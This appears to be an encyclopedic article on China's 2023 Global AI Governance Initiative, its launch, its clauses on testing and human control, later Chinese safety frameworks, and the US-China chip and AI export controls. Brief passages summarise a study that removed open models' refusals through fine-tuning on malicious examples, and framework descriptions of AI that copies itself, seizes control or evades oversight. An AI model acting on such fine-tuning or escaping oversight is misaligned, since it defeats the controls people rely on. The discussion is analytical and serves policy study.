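# China's Global AI Governance Initiative and the Third Belt and Road Forum (Beijing, 2023)

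## The Beijing forum and the announcement two weeks before Bletchley

The Global AI Governance Initiative (全球人工智能治理倡议; hereafter the AI initiative) is the Chinese government's eleven-point statement on how countries should develop, use and regulate artificial intelligence. President Xi Jinping announced it in Beijing on 18 October 2023. Its main themes are safety, national sovereignty and every country's right to develop AI, and it is not legally binding. Two weeks later, the United Kingdom hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where Chinese officials promoted the AI initiative and signed a joint declaration alongside the United States. The AI initiative also led to the World AI Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body founded in Shanghai in July 2026.

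### The forum and the speech

Xi made the announcement at the third Belt and Road Forum. The Belt and Road Initiative, begun in 2013, is China's programme of financing and building infrastructure and trade links abroad, including railways, ports, pipelines, power stations and, increasingly, digital networks. More than 150 countries have signed cooperation documents under it, and China has invited their leaders to three forums. The third, on 17 and 18 October 2023, marked the programme's tenth anniversary. The Council on Foreign Relations, in *China's Belt and Road Initiative Enters Its Second Decade*, counted 23 heads of state and government there, down from 37 in 2019 and 29 in 2017. The guest list that China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published in its *Chair's Statement of the Third Belt and Road Forum for International Cooperation* (2023) also has 23 foreign leaders, but that total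 includes Nigeria's vice president and a former president of Turkmenistan.

Europe accounted for more than half of the drop. *Which World Leaders Came to China's 3rd Belt and Road Forum* (The Diplomat, 2023) counts eleven European leaders in 2019 and three in 2023: Vladimir Putin, Viktor Orbán of Hungary and Aleksandar Vučić of Serbia. Putin's early acceptance may have deterred other Europeans. More innocent causes included the new war in the Middle East and the Asian Games, which had brought several Asian leaders to China less than a month before. Leaders from developing countries did not fill the gap, and only five came from Africa, the same number as in 2019. Although more than 150 countries sent someone, Xi was presenting a text that discusses developing countries at length to an audience that included fairly few of their leaders.

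Only two sentences of the speech were about AI. Xi (2023), in *建设开放包容、互联互通、共同发展的世界* ("Building an Open, Inclusive and Interconnected World for Common Development"), announced eight "major steps" that China would take. Under the third, two state banks would each open a financing window of 350 billion yuan (about $48 billion at the time) and the Silk Road Fund would receive another 80 billion yuan. Xi added that companies at the forum's business conference had concluded agreements worth $97.2 billion. AI came in the fifth step, on science and technology, after a promise to bring the number of joint laboratories to 100 and an offer of short-term work in China for young foreign scientists. Xi said that China would put forward the AI initiative at the forum, and that it was ready to talk with other countries and promote "sound, orderly and secure AI development". He attached no budget to the initiative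 and named no institution that would carry it out.

Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, called the text China's most comprehensive statement so far on international AI governance. In *AI Safety in China #4*, it took the choice of venue and speaker as a sign of the document's "prominent policy significance". That is compatible with the two sentences in Xi's speech, because Chinese officials have a reason to keep citing a policy he has named, however briefly. But the speech gives no reason to think the forum was about AI.

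### A text that China issued alone

Forum participants did not sign the AI initiative, and nothing in the official record indicates that they negotiated it. In the Chair's Statement, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs wrote that "China and relevant partners jointly launched" the initiatives on connectivity, green development and the digital economy, but that "China launched" the AI initiative. The ministry's *List of Multilateral Cooperation Deliverables of the Third Belt and Road Forum* (2023) uses the same wording for the AI initiative, which is item 7 of 89.

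Inclusion in that list is weak evidence that other governments agreed to the AI text. The Chair's Statement describes the list as a compilation of initiatives and conferences "jointly launched or agreed by relevant parties", but it also contains a trade expo that China simply said it would hold. The participants do not welcome or endorse the AI initiative anywhere in the Chair's Statement, although the ministry records their support for many other things.

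Only 13 other states, among them Argentina, Ethiopia, Kenya, Malaysia and Thailand, joined China at the same forum in proposing the *Beijing Initiative on the Belt and Road International Digital Economy Cooperation*, which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published. They proposed it on a "voluntary and non-binding basis", and its AI wording is milder than that of China's own AI initiative. In its sixteenth point, the signatories favour a people-centred approach, AI that is "safe, reliable and controllable", and the United Nations as the main channel for cooperation, all of which closely match the AI initiative. The joint text omits China's objections to "exclusive groups" and "unilateral coercive measures" in AI, the passages of the AI initiative that most plainly concern the United States. Perhaps the partners would not sign such language, or perhaps China never asked them to.

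### From the ministry's website to the United Nations

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs first published a summary, the *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), at 13:52 on 18 October, a few hours after Xi spoke. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, published the initiative itself the same day, according to Digital Policy Alert's entry *Global Artificial Intelligence (AI) Governance Initiative* (2023). The foreign ministry's English text, *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), is dated 20 October.

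China then took the text to the UN. Its ambassador there, Zhang Jun, wrote to Secretary-General António Guterres, who had spoken at the forum's opening. The *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* requested that the text be circulated under five General Assembly agenda items, ranging from technology for sustainable development to biological weapons and cybercrime. The UN issued it on 30 October as document A/78/565. Member states routinely circulate letters this way and the Assembly does not vote on them, so the letter shows where China wanted the discussion to take place but is not evidence that other states supported the initiative.

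Much of the AI initiative's content was older than the forum. The spokesperson for China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs presented it as part of the effort to advance three of Xi's broader programmes, the Global Development Initiative (2021), the Global Security Initiative (2022) and the Global Civilization Initiative (2023), which set out Chinese positions on aid and growth, on security between states, and on relations between cultures. *The Global Security Initiative Concept Paper* (February 2023) lists AI as the fifteenth of twenty areas for cooperation. In it, the Chinese government offered to develop "governance frameworks, standards and norms based on extensive consensus", and nearly the same phrase appears in the AI initiative. The concept paper also refers to two earlier Chinese position papers, on military uses of AI and on AI ethics.

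China had made these complaints before. It denounced the "malicious obstruction of other countries' technological development" in the ethics paper it submitted in Geneva in November 2022, as Sihao Huang notes in *Beijing's Vision of Global AI Governance*. In July 2023 Zhang Jun told the UN Security Council that "a certain developed country" was building "exclusive small clubs" to keep its technological lead. A month later Xi proposed an AI study group within BRICS, the grouping of large emerging economies. By October, Chinese diplomats had most of the initiative's elements and needed to combine them.

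### Why 18 October?

The announcement came during a busy two weeks for AI policy. On 17 October the United States tightened its export controls on advanced chips. On 26 October Guterres announced a UN advisory body on AI. On 30 October President Biden signed an executive order on AI, and the G7 countries published guiding principles and a code of conduct for AI developers under the Hiroshima process, which had begun in Japan that May. The Bletchley summit opened on 1 November. China's announcement could be read as a response to any of several of these events, and commentators have mostly chosen between Bletchley and the chip rules. A more mundane explanation is that the timing may have been set by the forum Xi was hosting that week.

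China did not schedule the forum around the Bletchley summit. On 25 July the Kremlin said that Putin had been invited to the forum in October, as AFP reported in The Moscow Times' *Putin 'Intends' to Visit China in October* (2023). The UK Government announced its summit's dates on 24 August, in *Iconic Bletchley Park to host UK AI Safety Summit in early November*, having said in June only that the summit would take place in the autumn. The forum's schedule can explain the day of China's AI announcement, but not why China made it at an infrastructure summit when it could have used its annual AI conference in Shanghai or the UN General Assembly in September.

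The case for pre-emption starts with the timing, which Huang called "striking" and thought helped China "set the tone" before the British summit. Chinese officials had eight weeks' notice of the date, and state media had already treated the meeting as a threat. On 17 September a China Daily editorial, *Sunak government politicizing AI if it hosts summit without Beijing's full participation* (2023), complained that the summit seemed "intended to enable the US-led club to impose their own rules". A government with that fear had reason to publish its own rules first. But two days later the British foreign secretary publicly confirmed China's invitation, which weakened the complaint somewhat, and China attended. China may have settled its position beforehand to upstage Britain, or simply to prepare for the summit. The February concept paper also counts against any strong version of the claim,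 because China was offering to write AI norms six months before Britain had chosen a date.

The chip rules are closer in time to the initiative, almost too close to have prompted it. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security released them in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023). *Biden's chip war against China is ramping up with new restrictions* (Boak, 2023) was published at 9:30 a.m. on the US East Coast, 9:30 p.m. in Beijing, and Xi spoke the next morning. By that afternoon, the state-run Global Times had contrasted Chinese openness with an American "blockade" in *China launches Global AI Governance Initiative, offering an open approach* (2023). Chatham House, in *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023), later read the initiative's passage on coercive measures as "seemingly in a nod to the US efforts".

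China could not have drafted and cleared an eleven-point state document overnight, but it knew that new US export controls were coming. Freifeld and Alper (2023), in *US warned China to expect updated export curbs this month*, reported at the start of October that Washington had told Beijing to expect new restrictions, possibly within days. The new controls also raised no new objection in principle, since the first round dated from October 2022 and the Chinese complaints that Huang collected begin a month later. The passages on supply chains and coercion therefore make most sense as a response to a year of American policy, although newspapers could present them as a response to the controls announced the night before.

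The forum explains the date of the announcement, and the chip controls explain some of the wording. Bletchley is the most plausible reason for putting AI on the programme that autumn, but it has the least direct evidence. The dates show what Chinese officials could have known when Xi spoke, but establishing their motives would require a dated draft or an account from someone who worked on the speech.

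### China at Bletchley

The British foreign secretary, James Cleverly, confirmed on 19 September that China was invited to the AI summit (Hughes, 2023, *China invited to Sunak's AI summit despite Westminster spy row*), despite a row over a parliamentary researcher whom police had arrested on suspicion of spying for China. The researcher denied spying. Cleverly argued that Britain could not protect its public from the risks of AI while excluding one of the leading AI nations. Iain Duncan Smith, a former Conservative leader, had already objected that China was not part of the "free world" (HuffPost UK, *China Invited To UK AI Summit Despite Commons Spy Row*).

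The quarrel lasted until the week before the summit. Forrest and Devlin (2023), in *Liz Truss 'deeply disturbed' by Sunak's invitation to China*, described how the former prime minister demanded that her successor, Rishi Sunak, withdraw the invitation. Truss argued that Beijing sees AI as a means of state control and that "no reasonable person expects China to abide by anything agreed" at such a meeting. Sunak replied that there could be "no serious strategy for AI" without at least trying to engage all the leading AI powers. Some critics of Beijing agreed with him, including the Conservative MP Bob Seely, who thought the invitation "broadly good news". As a compromise, the government planned to include Chinese officials on the first day and only "like-minded" countries on the second. Even then Sunak could not promise that the Chinese would come, and on 30 October Chatham House still thought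 they might withdraw at the last minute over the chip rules.

China attended the Bletchley summit, and Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, spoke at the opening plenary on 1 November. According to Concordia AI, he cited the AI initiative and called for stronger management of technological risks, for AI to remain under human control and for a larger voice for developing countries. The state news agency Xinhua reported in *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* that the delegation promoted the initiative at the meeting and planned bilateral talks. Wu does not raise coercive measures or exclusive groups in either account. If the accounts are complete on this point, China presented the parts of its text that the hosts could readily agree with, much as it had settled for milder AI language with its 13 partners in Beijing.

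The same day, China joined 27 other countries and the European Union in the Bletchley Declaration. The UK Government (2023) announced it as a shared understanding of the opportunities and risks of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The signatories agreed to identify risks of common concern, build scientific understanding of them and develop policies across borders to reduce them. Reuters, in the South China Morning Post's *China, US and EU agree to work together on artificial intelligence safety* (2023), called the presence of a Chinese vice minister a first for Western efforts to manage the technology's development. China signed this text on frontier AI safety outside the UN two days after the UN had circulated China's own proposal for governing AI within the UN. Sunak told Elon Musk in an interview afterwards that he was "pleased" China had taken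 part, and that its signature on the same communiqué as everyone else was "a good start".

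## What the initiative says about safety, testing and human control

The AI initiative takes only a few minutes to read. After three introductory paragraphs, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs sets out eleven unnumbered points, which in brief are:

1. Develop AI for human wellbeing, and use it against global problems such as climate change.
2. Respect other countries' sovereignty and laws when supplying AI to them, and do not use AI to interfere in their affairs.
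3. Develop AI "for good", keep it from terrorists and organised criminals, and be prudent with its military use.
4. Give all countries equal rights to develop and use AI, share it under open-source terms, and do not obstruct others.
5. Test AI according to risk, make it explainable and traceable, and keep it under human control.
6. Protect privacy and personal data.
7. Avoid bias and discrimination.
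8. Set ethical rules, review research against them, and make clear who is responsible.
9. Build international consensus gradually, with wide participation and respect for national differences.
10. Develop technology for governing AI, including AI that guards against AI risks.
11. Give developing countries more help and a larger voice, and discuss an international AI institution within the UN.

Nearly everything about the safety of AI systems themselves is in point 5, which is two sentences long in English. Point 3 deals with dangerous users.

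### Testing without a tester

In the AI initiative, China asks countries to "promote the establishment of" a risk-tiered testing system, which sorts AI systems by how much harm they could do and tests the riskier ones more strictly. A spam filter might need no test, while a system that runs part of a power grid would need a demanding one. The initiative doesn't define the risk levels or the thresholds between them, and it doesn't specify what the tests should look for, who should run them or what should happen to a system that fails. It also includes no duty to report results or accidents, and no penalties. The closest it comes to enforcement is in point 2 of the Chinese text, which says suppliers should accept the legal jurisdiction of the countries they serve (接受他国法律管辖). The English version omits those words.

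The initiative is a short declaration with little room for test protocols, but Chinese regulators were drafting numerical thresholds elsewhere. On 11 October 2023, a week before Xi's speech, a national standards committee known as TC260 released draft security requirements for generative AI services. According to Concordia AI, a provider would have to check at least 4,000 items of training data by hand, with a pass rate of 96%, and test the model on 1,000 questions, with a pass rate of 90%. The draft listed 31 kinds of security problem, including discrimination and content that violates "socialist core values", but the list did not cover the dangerous capabilities of the most advanced models.

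"Agile governance" (敏捷治理) means that regulators should adjust their measures quickly as technology changes. China pairs it with "tiered and category-based management", which treats systems differently according to their risk and type. This is reasonable for such a fast-moving technology. However, a government can also use agility as a reason to put off firm rules, and the AI initiative has no deadline to prevent this.

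Explainability is how well people can work out why a system produced a given output, and predictability is how well they can foresee what it will do. Under the initiative, developers should "improve" both, but it doesn't specify by how much. This is hard to do. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024) says that the inner workings of deep learning, the method behind most current AI, lead to "unpredictable and untraceable outputs".

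China also wants AI that people can review, monitor and trace. The Chinese verbs suggest somewhat more authority than the English ones. 审核 means to examine or audit, and 监督 means to supervise, whereas someone can "monitor" a system without any power over it. Tracing might mean following an output back to the model that produced it, or a decision back to the person responsible for it. Those are different engineering problems, and the text doesn't specify which one developers should solve.

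### The testing statement from Bletchley's second day

Two weeks later, another group of governments addressed some of these gaps. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records what leaders and companies agreed on 2 November, the second day of the Bletchley summit. It names ten countries, the European Union and ten AI companies or divisions, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and France's Mistral. It does not name China, which had signed the Bletchley Declaration the day before, or Alibaba and Tencent, which had sent people to the summit. China's absence is not evidence that it refused to sign, because the British hosts had planned the second day for "like-minded" countries.

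The participants agreed that models should be tested before and after deployment for harmful capabilities, especially those that threaten national security, public safety or society. Governments would make sure that outsiders evaluated the frontier models developed in their countries. They also planned to build their own testing capacity and to share results when it was safe. Britain launched an AI Safety Institute, whose first job was to prepare for the next generation of models.

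That is much more specific about who tests, when and for what than the Chinese clause is. But the participants set no thresholds or penalties either, and governments only recognised "their increasing role" in external evaluation. In its summary of the summit, the UK government (2023) wrote more firmly of "state-led testing of the next generation of models". The Chinese proposal is wider, since it covers AI of every kind and invites every country to take part. The Bletchley group remained small, and the same eleven participants returned in May 2024 for the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), again without China.

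In February 2025, China introduced its counterpart to the safety institutes, a network of existing research bodies called the China AI Safety and Development Association. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, found that the network mainly represents China abroad and does not test frontier models itself. Some of its members do, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and their evaluations cover risks ranging from outputs that might damage China's image to whether a model could help someone make dangerous chemicals. But Singer and colleagues saw little sign that the network had led to rigorous safety evaluation as a matter of domestic policy.

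### Whose control, and over what?

The initiative calls on developers to "ensure that AI always remains under human control". This is its most absolute demand and one of its least defined. Controllability (可控) is an established term in Chinese AI policy. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies notes in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* that it can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. An official who asks for "controllable" AI may therefore be worried about losing control of a system, a chatbot's political output or reliance on foreign chips.

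The opposite term, loss of control (失控), is not settled either. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), by the legal scholar Li Qiang, found no established definition of it in Chinese writing on AI. Under Li's proposed definition, loss of control occurs when a system fails to operate as people intended, or when people can no longer effectively oversee it and intervene.

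Li also borrowed a distinction from international law about when a state controls an armed group. A state has "overall control" if it finances or equips the group and helps plan its operations, but it has "effective control" of a particular act only if it ordered that act. If a company gave an AI agent a goal, a budget and access to its network, and the agent issued a thousand commands that nobody read, the company would have overall control of the agent but effective control of almost nothing it did. China's demand for human control could refer to either standard, and the two differ greatly when applied to AI agents.

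The English translation of point 1 can also mislead. It says AI development must rest on "ensuring social security and respecting the rights and interests of humanity". In the Chinese text, 社会安全 ("social security") means the security of society, including public order, not pensions or welfare payments. 人类权益 ("the rights and interests of humanity") is not the usual term for human rights, which is 人权 and appears nowhere in the document. The wording emphasizes the interests of humanity as a whole over rights that a person might claim against a government. China does ask for privacy and non-discrimination elsewhere, and it lists democracy and freedom among "common values", so the wording does not show indifference to individuals. But the initiative makes the security of society a condition for developing AI and does not do the same for human rights under their ordinary name.

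### Terrorists, criminals and armies

China asks countries to work together against the misuse of AI by terrorists, "extreme forces" and transnational organised crime groups. Concordia AI thought the mention of terrorism might mean that China was interested in sharing information internationally about such misuse. The AI initiative does not describe what these groups might do with AI, but a year later TC260 warned that AI could greatly reduce the skill a non-expert needs to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, and could find and exploit software vulnerabilities automatically. One of its remedies was to keep sensitive data on such weapons out of training sets.

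The initiative addresses military AI in one sentence, which says all countries, "especially major countries", should take a "prudent and responsible attitude" to it. This applies to China too, but it sets no limits, and the initiative proposes no rule on autonomous weapons or on human approval before an attack. The clause on human control does not provide such a rule, because it applies to research and development bodies and does not mention armed forces.

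### A public model with dangerous cyber skills

Suppose a company has trained a model that can find unknown flaws in widely used software and write working attacks on them. It wants to release the model as open-weight, so that anyone can download, run and alter it. This would fit point 4, since China wants AI technologies to be "available to the public under open-source terms". But under point 5, the company should keep its AI traceable and always under human control.

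While the model runs only on the company's own servers, the company can log requests, block a suspicious customer, restore an earlier version or shut the model down. Once the weights are public, a stranger can run a copy on private machines, where the company has no logs and no way of knowing who the user is. The company can publish a safer version, but the old copies will still work. Someone can also modify a copy and pass it on under another name.

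Training the model to refuse dangerous requests does not solve this. Concordia AI described a 2023 study in which researchers at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Fudan University and the University of California, Santa Barbara retrained several open models, two of them Chinese, on 100 malicious examples. After an hour on one graphics processor, the models produced harmful content and were still largely useful for ordinary tasks. Those models are old now, but anyone who holds a model's weights can still retrain it in this way. A test before release would therefore have to measure what the model can do after somebody has removed its refusals.

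Humans keep limited control of the model because someone has to start each copy. A copy controlled by a criminal is still dangerous, and if the person who starts a copy leaves it running unsupervised as an agent, the developer cannot step in.

The two points do not strictly contradict each other. The Chinese text only "encourages" (鼓励) open-sourcing, where the English has "call for", and neither version requires a company to publish every model. A government could make openness the default and withhold models in the highest risk tier, but it would need a threshold for that tier, which the AI initiative lacks. Release could also improve safety, because defenders could use the same model to find and repair flaws, including in countries with few security experts. Point 10 encourages the use of AI against AI risks. Whether this benefit outweighs the danger depends largely on whether defenders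 can patch their systems faster than attackers can exploit them.

### The safety framework of 2024 and 2025

Chinese officials soon began turning the AI initiative into technical guidance. At a TC260 meeting in the same week as the Bletchley summit, Gao Lin of the CAC proposed using the initiative as a guiding framework for standards, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting. In September 2024, TC260 published its AI Safety Governance Framework with the stated aim of implementing the initiative.

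TC260's framework fills several of the gaps. It recommends registering systems whose computing and reasoning capacities reach "a certain threshold", though it gives no number. It also says service providers should promptly report safety incidents to the authorities. For traceability, it proposes digital certificates for public AI systems and labels on AI-generated content. The framework also describes AI that acquires resources, copies itself and tries to "seize control from humans". To counter this, it proposes emergency controls for AI in key sectors, such as government and critical infrastructure, but this is a weak measure because a self-copying system would not necessarily stay in those sectors.

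Version 2.0 followed in September 2025, with five risk levels from low to "extremely serious" (SESEC, *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*). A system's level depends on its intelligence, application and scale of use. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, called the framework the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open-weight models. It includes a warning that criminals could more easily train "malicious models". They found the remedy "unsatisfying" because it amounts to better assessment of how flaws spread from one model to another. The framework's "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations are more substantial, but they depend on someone being able to reach every running copy.

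Neither version is binding. The CAC announcement in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes version 2.0 as a "technical document". Sheehan and Singer still take it seriously, because they think its main audience is domestic and because China quickly turns such guidance into standards. TC260 had drafted a plan for the necessary standards within four months of the first version, and some standards on labelling AI-generated content were in force by October 2025. Labelling is the part of traceability that best serves the Communist Party's long-standing interest in controlling information, which may explain why those standards came first. Work on a formal standard for grading risks was only beginning when TC260 invited organisations to help draft one, ten days after it released version 2.0.

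### AI agents and "loss of control" in July 2026

By 2026 Chinese regulators were applying these ideas to AI agents, which carry out tasks with little direct supervision. *China issues guidelines to regulate, promote AI agents* (Yang, 2026) reports that the CAC and two other government bodies issued domestic guidelines that spring. On 17 July the CAC proposed an international initiative on agents at the World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai. The initiative calls for common methods of identifying agents, shared technical interfaces, and safeguards in agents' design, deployment and operation, according to CADE's *China proposes global cooperation initiative for AI agents*. Common identification could help investigators trace an action to a particular agent. But the proposal is voluntary, and its main purpose is to let agents from different companies and countries work together.

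Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026) uses firmer language. It says that agents must have "clearly defined decision-making authority and behavioral boundaries" and that leading companies should fit their models with "necessary guardrails". The statement repeats the AI initiative's demand for human control and now favours open source "in a responsible manner". It is more tentative about tiered management, which it says countries should "explore", whereas China's 2023 text called on them to "carry out" such management.

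Xi's speech opening the conference, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), went further on control. He repeated that AI must always be under human control and called for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Near the end he urged countries to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" (失控).

Three specialists writing for DigiChina drew different conclusions from the speech. Arcesati, the only one to discuss the phrase, called it Xi's first known mention of loss of control specific to AI. She thought it probably referred to AI systems misbehaving, but saw no clear sign that China's leaders share the concern about alignment, common among international safety researchers, that a system may pursue aims its makers did not intend. An essay in the party's leading theory journal the day before had used human control in a broader sense,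 to mean preserving human judgment and power.

Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group focused more on Xi's reference to "inherent and secondary" risks, and saw a "subtle but meaningful" shift as Chinese models approached the frontier. Lu left open whether the shift was strategic or opportunistic, and noted that China still places only modest requirements on the underlying models. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China treated the speech mainly as a signal to regulators. She expected more testing of capabilities before release and stricter limits on what companies may publish, even though Xi had renewed his support for open source.

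Arcesati's caution seems right, because the Chinese terms are so broad. She suggested that "inherent" risks might point to safety flaws in model design. But in 2024 TC260 had listed biased data and even foreign export restrictions under that heading, and uncontrollable AI under a different one. "Loss of control" is just as broad. In passages of version 2.0 quoted by Tsinghua CISS, it covers terrorists obtaining knowledge of weapons as well as AI that competes with people for control. The passage on competing AI shows that Chinese officials had written about AI escaping human direction ten months before Xi spoke, but not how much weight Xi gives the idea. If Schaefer's forecast comes true, the details of the new tests will be better evidence of that, particularly whether they cover self-copying and evasion of oversight or mostly forbidden content.

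## Equal rights to develop AI, sovereignty and export controls

The AI initiative is more contentious on relations between states than on testing AI or keeping it under human control, to which few governments would object. In point 4, China says every country has an equal right to develop AI and condemns those who obstruct it. In point 2, it asks suppliers of AI to obey the laws of the countries they sell to and to stay out of those countries' politics. China has not dropped either idea, and in November 2025 it submitted the initiative again, to a UN commission on science and technology for development (China, 2025).

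### From equal rights to a case against chip controls

All countries, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs wrote, should have equal rights to develop and use AI "regardless of their size, strength, or social system". The same point opposes "exclusive groups", "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". It does not connect these statements formally, but together they imply an argument:

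1. Every state has an equal right to develop and use AI.
2. A state that withholds chips from another, or joins a group that does so, obstructs that right.
3. Obstructing another state's right is wrong.
4. Unilateral coercive measures such as chip controls are therefore wrong.

If an equal right to develop AI means only that nobody may forbid a country to develop it, the United States can refuse to sell its chips without infringing that right. To object to the export controls on this ground, China needs a stronger right, either to other countries' technology or at least to buy from anyone willing to sell. A right to buy from willing sellers is easier to defend, and it counts against American policy because Nvidia wants to sell to China and Washington restricts what it can sell. The controls also cover chips that foreign factories make with American technology, which goes beyond refusing to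 sell one's own goods.

Chinese diplomats generally use "unilateral" for sanctions that the UN Security Council has not authorised. China has voted for UN sanctions on North Korea, so it accepts that some states can be denied some technologies. But it can veto any chip controls on China that are proposed in the Council. Its objection to exclusive groups is aimed at countries that would act together outside the UN.

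The Chinese text opposes "malicious" (恶意) obstruction of other countries' AI and "malicious" disruption of the supply chain. The official English translation omits "malicious" both times, which makes the two objections broader. Washington can answer the Chinese version of these charges by saying that it acts for security and not out of malice, and the initiative names nobody to judge whether that is true. But the Chinese text also opposes using technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures to create barriers to development, and that objection does not depend on motive.

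### What the American rules restrict

The first US rule, issued on 7 October 2022, required a licence to export a chip to China if it passed thresholds for both processing power and the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips. Training a large model takes thousands of chips working together, so connection speed seemed a good way to identify chips suited to that work. The rule also restricted equipment for making advanced chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its best chips with slower connections, which it could still legally sell to China.

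The US Commerce Department ended that with its October 2023 rule. It dropped the connection threshold, so that processing power alone could trigger the controls, and added a test of processing power relative to chip size, which made it harder to get round the limit with many smaller chips. It extended the controls to foreign subsidiaries of companies headquartered in China. It also tightened the limits on chipmaking equipment and blacklisted more Chinese companies, which Global Times complained about the next day.

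Chinese companies that were not allowed to buy advanced Nvidia processors could still pay for time on them in other countries, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department restricted exports to data centres that provide "significant volumes" of computing to companies from countries under US arms embargoes, including China, according to *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026). Data centres must now investigate who owns their customers. Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that the department also imposed new licence requirements on Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it saw a "higher-than-normal risk" that buyers would pass chips on.

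White House adviser Kevin Hassett said at the end of November that the United States would tighten its export controls again if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China (Tao, 2026, *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*).

### The security argument in Washington and Beijing

The American case for the controls is that chips are general-purpose. A company can buy a cluster to train a medical model and later use it to train one that finds flaws in foreign computer networks, and the seller cannot reliably tell. Johnson links the latest rule to growing concern about AI's role in hacking and the design of biological weapons. Those harms would mostly affect people outside the buyer's country, and an equal right to develop AI does not obviously include a right to be supplied with the means to cause them.

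China usually answers that the United States "continues to overstretch the concept of national security", as its Ministry of Commerce put it in *MOFCOM Spokesperson's Remarks on the U.S. Adding Multiple Chinese Entities* (2025). This criticism has some merit. The chip rules apply to Chinese companies whatever they intend to do with the chips, and Washington has not always treated the danger as grave. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell approved Chinese customers the H200, a powerful chip one generation behind its best, in return for a quarter of the revenue. Taking a share of the sales makes it harder to argue that the chip is too dangerous to sell. But the danger could be real even if American policy is inconsistent, and by 2026 China was making much the same national security argument about its own technology.

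China had restricted technology exports long before that. The *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2023), which two ministries issued two months after the AI initiative, bans the export of some technologies and restricts many more. In October 2025 the commerce ministry defended new export controls on rare earths, metals needed for many electronic and military products, by citing their military uses (*MOFCOM Spokesperson's Remarks on China's Recent Economic and Trade Policies and Measures* (2025)).

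In July 2026 Reuters reported that Chinese officials had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced AI models, including open ones. According to the story, published in The Straits Times as *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), Chinese authorities were deeply worried that Washington might use Mythos, an Anthropic model built for cybersecurity work, against China.

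On 16 October the government published draft controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. They would ban exports of AI that generates malicious code and of the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data. They could also restrict exports of models with two trillion parameters or more, which would include Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max (Chan 2026, *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports*). The commerce ministry said the aim was to "ensure that AI always remains under human control", and in Xinhua's Chinese account the phrase matches point 5 of the AI initiative word for word. China was citing the initiative's safety clause to justify the restrictions, although the equality clause says countries should share such technology.

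The two countries' controls differ. China's draft names no target country and exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or academic papers. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft also does not cover access through websites, apps or programming interfaces, and that it promises simplified licensing for open-source exports. Public comment closed on 15 November, but exporters have had to register certain transfers since the day of the announcement. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing by 22 October, so the interim system has not stopped open models from leaving the country.

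Chinese officials also pointed out that other major economies have export controls (Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026)). In Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the trade scholar Cui Fan listed the United States, the EU and Japan among economies that regularly manage technology exports. This is a fair defence of China's draft, but it is inconsistent with the strongest form of the 2023 argument, because if withholding AI technology for security is normal, China can object only to the breadth or motive of the American rules.

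In the draft, China promises easier exports between members of the new World AI Cooperation Organization. This fits the initiative badly because access would then depend partly on belonging to a group, although a group that any country may join would not be "exclusive" in the sense China condemned.

### Countries without a frontier laboratory

China makes the equality argument on behalf of developing countries and counts itself among them. In the Institute of Geoeconomics' *How AI fits into China's raft of global initiatives* (2023), Naoko Eto argued that keeping the position of a developing country gives China an advantage by setting it apart from other industrialised nations, despite its cutting-edge technology. In DigiChina's *Forum* on the 2026 Shanghai conference, the editor Johanna Costigan called China's claim "increasingly strained". Chinese incomes are still well below American ones,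 and China was behind the United States in AI when it wrote the initiative. But other countries now want China's models, and it is deciding on what terms to provide them.

Exclusion still causes harm. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals off its most advanced models, Fable and Mythos. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone, The Straits Times reported. Washington later lifted the order, but any hospital in Nairobi or bank in Jakarta that relied on Fable would have lost access overnight because of a decision its own government had no part in.

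Zhang Shuyan and Chen Zhimin (2026) of Fudan University studied "sovereign AI", meaning state-led AI development intended to keep some independence, in Brazil and Indonesia. Both are among the countries that now need new chip licences. Zhang and Chen argue that many countries in the Global South lack technical resources and have too little say in the rules, and that sovereign AI can help with both. The new licences illustrate their argument, as they require a Brazilian data centre to ask for American approval because of what somebody else might do with its chips.

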